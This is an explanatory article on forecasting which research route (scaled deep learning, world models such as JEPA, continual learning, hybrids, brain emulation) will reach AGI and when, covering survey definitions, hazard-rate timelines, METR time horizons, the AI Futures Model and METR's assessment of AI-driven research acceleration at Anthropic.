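# Forecasting which research route will reach artificial general intelligence, and when

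## What a research route is and how its success is forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Unlike a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI could draft a contract or find a fault in software about as well as a professional. Researchers are pursuing several quite different methods of building AGI. They disagree about which can work and how soon, and governments and companies are already making plans that depend on the answers.

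### How the definition moves the date

Much of the spread in published dates comes from people forecasting different things under one name. For example, the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both questions concerned what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them, and both excluded work for which being human is a qualification, such as sitting on a jury. The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

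These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they do not know what causes it. One possibility is that the labour question came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Another is that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may also have confused "machines could do this" with "machines have taken over". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes that mistake when it describes the 2116 figure as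 requiring economic deployment, which the wording of the question ruled out.

Newer forecasts have the same problem. On Metaculus, a site that pools probability estimates from anyone who submits them, the median forecast in 2026 was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts and practised forecasters, uses a stricter threshold. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast in June 2026 was 2050. Four months later, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" but gave no definition, and Lee questions how anyone will judge whether the prediction was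 right.

Some people think AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* that generally intelligent systems exist by "reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test.

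Part of the confusion clears up once generality is separated from level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats them as two dimensions. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability but is narrow. The first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, AGI arrived with the language models of several years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI early on, sets the bar by how a system learns. He thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does, whereas today's models are trained on the whole internet. Because their definitions differ, the two men could agree on every fact about a given model and still disagree by decades on the date of AGI.

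The dispute is only partly about definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations from the same data, still reach very different dates when they use the same definition. But a date is close to useless unless the forecaster defines AGI and specifies which stage the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use in products, and both from measurable effects on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

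### The main routes

A route is a research programme that could lead to AGI, defined by its method. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes three: programmers could devise intelligent algorithms from scratch, borrow some principles of the brain's architecture, or copy a particular brain. The first has since grown so much that it needs dividing, and most of the debate now concerns four routes.

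The leading AI companies are taking the route of scaled deep learning. Engineers train a very large neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) to predict text and other data. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that succeeds at a task, and use it as an agent that carries out long jobs with software tools.

A second group of researchers wants a different learning method because they doubt that predicting data at ever greater scale yields the right kind of understanding. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes a system that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it, instead of learning to predict the next word.

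Hybrid systems join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules and logic of the sort that programmers once wrote by hand.

Whole brain emulation relies as little as possible on a theory of intelligence. Scientists would scan one person's brain in detail, turn the scan into a model, and run the model on a computer so that it behaves as the original would. Eth distinguishes this from what he calls neuromorphic AGI, which borrows certain features of brains in general without copying any particular person's brain.

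These four camps overlap more than their names suggest. Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters into two groups: "scaling maximalists", who expect more computing power and incremental improvements to suffice, and "paradigm shift advocates", who expect that AGI will require something more. Most of the second group still expects AGI to come through deep learning. If a company built AGI from a huge neural network with a reworked architecture and an attached logic engine, three of the four camps could plausibly claim to have been right. Today's language models already call on other programs for tasks they do poorly. A forecast that scaling will lead to AGI is therefore of little use unless the forecaster specifies how much invention still counts as scaling.

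### Whether, when, and whether first

People who argue about a route are usually arguing about one of three things:

1. Could this route ever produce AGI, given unlimited time and money?
2. If it could, when would it?
3. Would it get there before the others?

Confidence that a route can work doesn't determine when it will work or whether it will come first. Someone who believes that a mind is what a brain does may be nearly certain that a faithful enough whole brain emulation would be intelligent, but may also expect it to take a century and arrive long after some other intelligent machine. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without probes small enough to observe what happens inside the synapses of a living brain. His claim is about timing and doesn't imply that emulation is impossible in principle.

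He also considers the order of arrival separately, for two reasons. First, whichever type of AGI arrives first changes the conditions for developing the others. For example, emulated researchers, running much faster than biological ones, could build an AGI from scratch. Second, progress on one route can help another. Better hardware helps all of them, and the neuroscience that emulation needs also helps people who only want to borrow some of the brain's methods, so money spent on emulation might produce a neuromorphic AGI first.

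Conversely, a researcher can give scaled deep learning no better than an even chance of ever sufficing and still call it the most likely winner, because she thinks nothing else could be ready for decades. A judgement about one route also does not settle when AGI will arrive. LeCun, according to Sarma and colleagues, holds that language models of the present type can never reach human level. Yet he has also said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", with some chance of a much longer wait. Newspaper accounts of "AI sceptics" tend not to distinguish doubt about the favoured route from doubt that AGI will arrive soon.

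### Timelines, medians and hazard rates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. It spreads 100% of belief over all the years to come, with some of it, possibly, on "never". Grace and colleagues, for instance, had each respondent give three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The year 2047 is where the average curve for HLMI crosses 50%. The same curve had already reached 10% by 2027, so the single number hides a great deal. (It is also a conditional number: the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.)

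The easiest way to build a timeline by hand is to use hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before then. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 who expects an unusually ambitious training run in 2029 might give AGI a hazard rate of 5% for 2027, 10% for 2028, 20% for 2029, and 10% for each later year.

| Year | Hazard rate | Chance that AGI arrives in this year | Chance that it has arrived by the year's end |
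|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 2029 | 20% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| 2030 | 10% | 6.8% | 38.4% |
| 2031 | 10% | 6.2% | 44.6% |
| 2032 | 10% | 5.5% | 50.1% |

The entry for 2029 is 20% of the 85.5% chance that AGI has not arrived before then. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029, yet the forecaster thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that 2029 will end without AGI. Her median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, is 2032, and the chance does not reach 90% until 2048. Timelines for AGI typically have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can be late by any amount.

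If 2029 passes without AGI and the forecaster keeps the same hazard rates for the remaining years, her median moves from 2032 to 2036 because the year she considered most likely has passed. A forecast that moves later as time passes may therefore be consistent, although one that keeps moving later forever is a bad sign.

Journalists have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, which was roughly their most likely year. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported a large delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares Kokotajlo's medians instead. His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at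 virtually all cognitive tasks had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than the headlines implied. By April 2026 his median for a nearer milestone, an "automated coder", had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

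A timeline for a single route answers all three questions about it. The curve's eventual height is the chance that the route ever works, its shape shows when, and comparing it with the other routes' curves shows which is likely to be first. If the imaginary forecaster's 10% a year continued for ever, the total chance of success would approach 100%. If her numbers described only one route, she would therefore have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that it must eventually succeed. If she instead puts a 30% chance on its never working, and keeps her hazard rates for the case in which it can, every figure in the last column shrinks by 30%. The chance of success by the end of 2032 drops to 35%, and the median moves to 2038. If she put more than 50% on "never", the route would have no median date at all. People who disagree about when a route will succeed quite often disagree, without saying so,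 about whether it will succeed at all.

### Where the numbers come from

Forecasters produce such a curve in four main ways. Trend extrapolation extends a steadily growing quantity, such as the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, to a level that the forecaster equates with AGI. Models of inputs estimate how much computing power or research effort AGI requires and when developers will have it. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, started from estimates of the computation in a human brain and gave a median date of about 2050. Historical priors start from how long comparable inventions or research goals took, before the forecaster considers current systems. Surveys collect the judgement of researchers or of people with good forecasting records, and prediction sites do the same continuously.

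Little of this evidence is about specific routes. Grace and colleagues asked about machines without specifying how they would be built, so 2047 is a date for whichever method succeeds first, and any particular route can only succeed then or later. Extrapolations, by contrast, use data almost entirely from scaled deep learning, so they give no information about a learning method that nobody has invented or a brain that nobody has scanned. A survey respondent who expects the current route to stall and a new one to succeed in the 2040s can therefore accept all of an extrapolator's data and still reject the projected date.

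## The view that the current route is enough

Forecasters who accept the projected date usually have a reason besides the trend. They think large neural networks, trained further by reinforcement learning and used as agents, are learning to do AI research. Such a system wouldn't need every ability that AGI requires, only enough skill at research to work out how to build what is missing. Its help would make the search faster than it would be with people alone.

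Deep learning's record encourages people who hold this view. Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), points out that critics have spent ten years naming its limits and that it has overcome one after another. He takes two of the currently proposed limits seriously: today's models learn little from the work they do, and they need far more data than a person does. People who hold the automated-research view see these gaps as open research problems that AI will help solve, while a sceptic would see them as a reason to expect a new paradigm.

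Most of the evidence that AI can do research concerns coding. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test in which a model must fix a bug in real software. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On another test, CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

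An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research, because researchers do much besides coding. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, tried to estimate the increase in research. Every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. That condition could easily be false, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

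### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devised the measure that forecasters use most. It records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. If that horizon is four hours, the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, though the model may finish much sooner. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter.

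In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024, and recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate the horizon grows 8-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

In METR's latest update, from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added open-ended tasks and tasks they estimate would take people far longer than any in the original set. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff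 found none of the designs useful. Deciding what to test is closer to research than fixing a bug, so this result is evidence against assuming that progress in coding carries over to research.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that between two and thirty minutes, extra human time makes a task barely any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Above thirty minutes, METR's straight line fits fairly well. So some of the early doublings took little improvement in ability, while the later ones, which forecasters now rely on, look sounder.

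### How the AI Futures Model works

To estimate a date for AGI from a time horizon, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project built a simulation of an AI company's research.

Its central quantity is effective compute, E = C × S, where C is the computing power used to train a model and S is the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, S doubles, and if C stays the same, E doubles too. Capability rises with the logarithm of E. More capable AI then helps researchers raise S further, creating a feedback loop.

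The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI worth more to a company than all its software engineers. In the original version, the authors extended METR's trend to the horizon they thought an automated coder would need. They then bent the line down to account for shortages of chips, money, energy or recruits, and up to account for AI's help with research. They also expected each doubling to come more easily than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

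Once AI does the coding, a company can set up experiments very quickly, but its computing power limits how many it can run. How much it learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has the taste of the best human researcher. A company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

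After that, each doubling of effective compute improves the AI's taste, but good ideas become harder to find. Let m be the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If m is greater than β, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips, until it reaches physical limits. Under Lifland's original settings, this had a 38% chance of happening. Otherwise progress may still be quick, or it may fizzle out until the company gets more computing power.

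Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives somewhere in this last stage. It is the milestone closest to AGI and the one the simulation handles worst. AI Futures Project describes the conversion from skill at AI research to general skill as very rough.

### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

The simulation is the successor to a simpler one used for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). That scenario was written one period at a time and has two endings, one in which AI development slows down and one in which it becomes a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing and that other team members had later medians. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

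The new model, published at the end of 2025 and clarified in January 2026, moved the forecast date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Most of the change came from revised modelling rather than new evidence. The revised model gave a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Lifland then added more than a year to the model's result to allow for mistakes he couldn't foresee and possible shortages of training data. His median was 2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

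Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a major advance that broke the trend. The AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts three times since giving a median of 2034, so reports that still cite that date are out of date.

In April 2026 the medians moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project attributed this partly to METR's revised set of tasks, which showed faster growth, and to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady doubling every four months, that reduction alone brings the date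 forward by about six months. Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model, also wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already looked much too conservative a month or so later.

By then the reliance on time horizons had drawn criticism. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival model that doesn't use them. It objects that changing a single setting in the AI Futures Model, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

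Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, largely accepted the point in August and gave most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 when counted from August 2026. The full simulation adds the effect of AI on research and gives an earlier date.

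These inputs are uncertain. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while in an internal survey in April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. METR (2026) thinks its figure is too low because developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two. If Kokotajlo had started from 1.04 instead of 2, his simple calculation would have given a date almost two years later.

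The forecasters also tried a third method, which extrapolates the relationship between a model's capability and its developer's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people guessed the inputs for every method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that they were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

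| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's | Brendan Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Since August these dates have been based on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They would be later if governments or companies slowed it down.

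### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these forecasts depended on guesses about how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies. METR was able to study this inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models without charge. However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

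METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

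With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The cause of the speed-up matters more to the forecasts than its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an industry-wide speed-up on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models were improving two to three times as fast as others. A new training method can therefore produce such a speed-up without AI doing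 the research.

Outsiders cannot check METR's 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The evaluators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had, if anything, played down the speed-up, although a company about to sell shares might be suspected of exaggerating its progress, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,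 2026) places the assessment in the run-up to Anthropic's stock market debut. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A small public experiment also supports this view. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with only one task, and the task had a clear score, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

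### From a doubling to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A rough calculation gives the same figure, since METR's measured pace exceeds the old one by 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. In August, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

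A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers have to become several times as productive to double the overall pace.

The group then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration, until AI's research taste is good enough | July or September 2027 |
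| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the extra speed-up that each point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating loop | some time in 2027 |
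| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This is a drastic change for Lifland, whose median in August for the automated coder, an easier milestone than a SAR, was January 2030.

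Most of the table's six rows rest on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The last row also keeps only the runs that produced a result the authors had thought very unlikely. That would be right if METR had measured the speed-up exactly, but its estimate was imprecise enough that it would have accepted a total speed-up of only 1.3. When an imprecise measurement gives a surprising result, the true value is probably closer to what one expected beforehand. The authors partly correct for this kind of error. When they also require the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later.

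Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but gives a SAR in 2027 a probability of a little under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

### The slower reading of the same route

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, believes in the current route but expects it to take much longer. His median date for full automation is 2040, citing limits on compute, experiments and data.

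Companies have increased effective compute partly by spending far more on chips each year, but spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. The AI Futures Model allows for the resulting slowdown in compute growth, so the disagreement is about whether AI will take over research before that slowdown happens.

Experiments are harder to assess. AI can write code for many more experiments than a company has the chips to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that extra chips also explain much of what METR saw at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. If compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model of Greenblatt's implies 1.24 times the usual progress with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks this growth is very likely, because a company whose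 researchers become more productive has a strong reason to let them run more experiments.

He also doubts reports of how much AI helps researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their own work by as much as twelvefold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up, which would account for most of METR's result, has odd implications. By his calculation, Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar choice, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute. Tadepalli converts this into a 1.3-fold speed-up of their work and only about a 1.1-fold speed-up of overall progress. But OpenAI's question compared its best models with the older GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli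 therefore expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher.

He also cites Google DeepMind, whose recent models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If automated research were already decisive, he argues, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

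The forecasters reply that better research taste can make up for scarce compute. A researcher who chooses experiments well learns more from each chip, and a company with almost unlimited AI labour can turn to research that needs fewer large experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. The first row of the table requires only that the recent pace continue until late 2027, not that it increase. But if Tadepalli is right about the cause, keeping up that pace means the supply of chips for experiments must keep growing unusually fast. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from chips and how much from AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the material that might help.

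The shortage of data matters most after a SAR arrives. An AI company can test ideas about AI on its own computers and often gets a clear score within days. In many other fields, results come slowly and are hard to judge, and the data an AI would need to learn the work may not exist yet. Lifland lengthened his forecasts partly for this reason. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because a SAR can build better AI. Tadepalli replies that METR's assessment concerns only the automation of AI research, so it gives someone who expected progress to stall between a SAR and TED-AI no reason to change that view.

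## The view that a different learning method is needed

Someone who expects progress to stall between a SAR and TED-AI usually has a particular missing ability in mind. Some researchers think that today's language models lack such an ability, that more scale won't supply it, and that AGI will therefore come from another learning method. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents shared their doubt that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. But the researchers who hold this view disagree with one another about what is missing almost as much as they disagree with the big AI companies.

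Supporters of scaling cannot easily dismiss Ilya Sutskever's criticism, because he co-founded OpenAI and helped start the scaling. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012–2020 was an age of research, 2020–2025 was an age of scaling, and the field is now returning to research. He expects more data and computing power to bring further progress, but probably not another leap like those of the past decade. He thinks models generalise far worse than people do, meaning that what they learn carries over poorly to new situations.

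Outsiders can't judge Ilya Sutskever's proposed learning method because he has not described it. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $7 billion by late August 2026 without showing a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It had also published no research, though investors were hinting that its first model was close. His return to research still involves powerful chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports a deal for some of the most powerful hardware on sale.

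### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, which predicts how the physical world will change and how actions will affect it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. His alternative changes what a system has to predict.

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so training raises p. This works because the vocabulary is a finite list, often of around 100,000 tokens. But a video clip of a glass sliding off a table could continue in too many ways to list, and these differ mostly in details such as glints, shadows and the paths of splinters. A model that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on these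 details, or averages the possibilities into a blur.

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, predicts a summary of what comes next:

1. An encoder turns what the system has seen, x, into a list of numbers, s(x), called a representation.
2. A second encoder turns what happens next, y, into its own representation, s(y).
3. A predictor takes s(x), and often the action that someone took, and produces a guess at s(y).
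4. Training reduces the distance between the guess and s(y).

The system does not have to reproduce y itself. An unpredictable detail can only add to the error, so the encoders learn to leave it out. The representation of the falling glass can include that it breaks but omit the position of each splinter.

This freedom also lets the system predict perfectly without learning anything, because both encoders can output the same numbers for every input. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, and another is to penalise the system unless different inputs get different representations. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because the text determines the right answer.

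A trained JEPA can also plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead, and takes the first step of the sequence that ends closest to the goal. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta tried this with V-JEPA 2, which they trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, succeeding about 65–80% of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but moving objects is still very far from doing a professional's job.

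LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints that researchers close to him released in May 2026. The preprints include a proof supporting JEPA's training target, but they also show that current models are still brittle. The company is unlikely to give a date for AGI. Its chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, objects to the term and says that AMI does not chase labels, according to 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026).

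Google DeepMind is also working on world models, in its Genie project, and OpenAI has explored video models that learn some physics. AMI's Pascale Fung argues in 雷峰網's *AMI Labs 冯雁* that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate what they predict. The contrast between JEPA and language models is easy to overstate, though, because a language model's inner layers also hold abstract representations, even though its training error is measured in tokens. LeCun's case therefore depends on the claim that predicting text or pixels is an inefficient way to learn how the world works. The most direct evidence for that claim would be a JEPA with the breadth of a language model, and none has come close yet.

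### Sutton, Silver and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, instead criticizes language models because they stop learning when their developers release them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sutton and his former student, he points out that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change while people use it. Users can give it new facts to read, but he thinks forming new concepts requires changing the weights. He calls language models an amazing breakthrough and puts skill with language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

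Sutton's argument starts from what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton rejects synthetic data because a program that generates training data is a very small world compared with the real one. Javed adds that people must decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

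The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from one new example can damage much of what a network already knew. Javed cites the coding tool Cursor as an example of a partial solution. Its developers collect data from many users and then update the model in one batch. That does not help someone who wants to teach her own copy something specific.

Sutton proposes two changes to training. In the simplest form of training, each weight w changes by −αg, where g is the rate at which the error changes with that weight and α is the step size, which engineers choose. Sutton would instead have the system learn a separate step size for each weight, so that weights holding established knowledge barely change. He would also use continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety during ordinary training.

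Sutton's group published a test of continual backprop in *Nature* in 2024. With ordinary training, a network that learned 2,000 image-recognition tasks one after another got steadily worse at learning new ones, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. Continual backprop prevented the decline. This is good evidence that a network can stay able to learn, but remembering the old tasks is a separate problem. Sutton relies on the individual step sizes for that, and he hopes to make the combination work "in the next couple years". Javed says developers could not apply it to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch.

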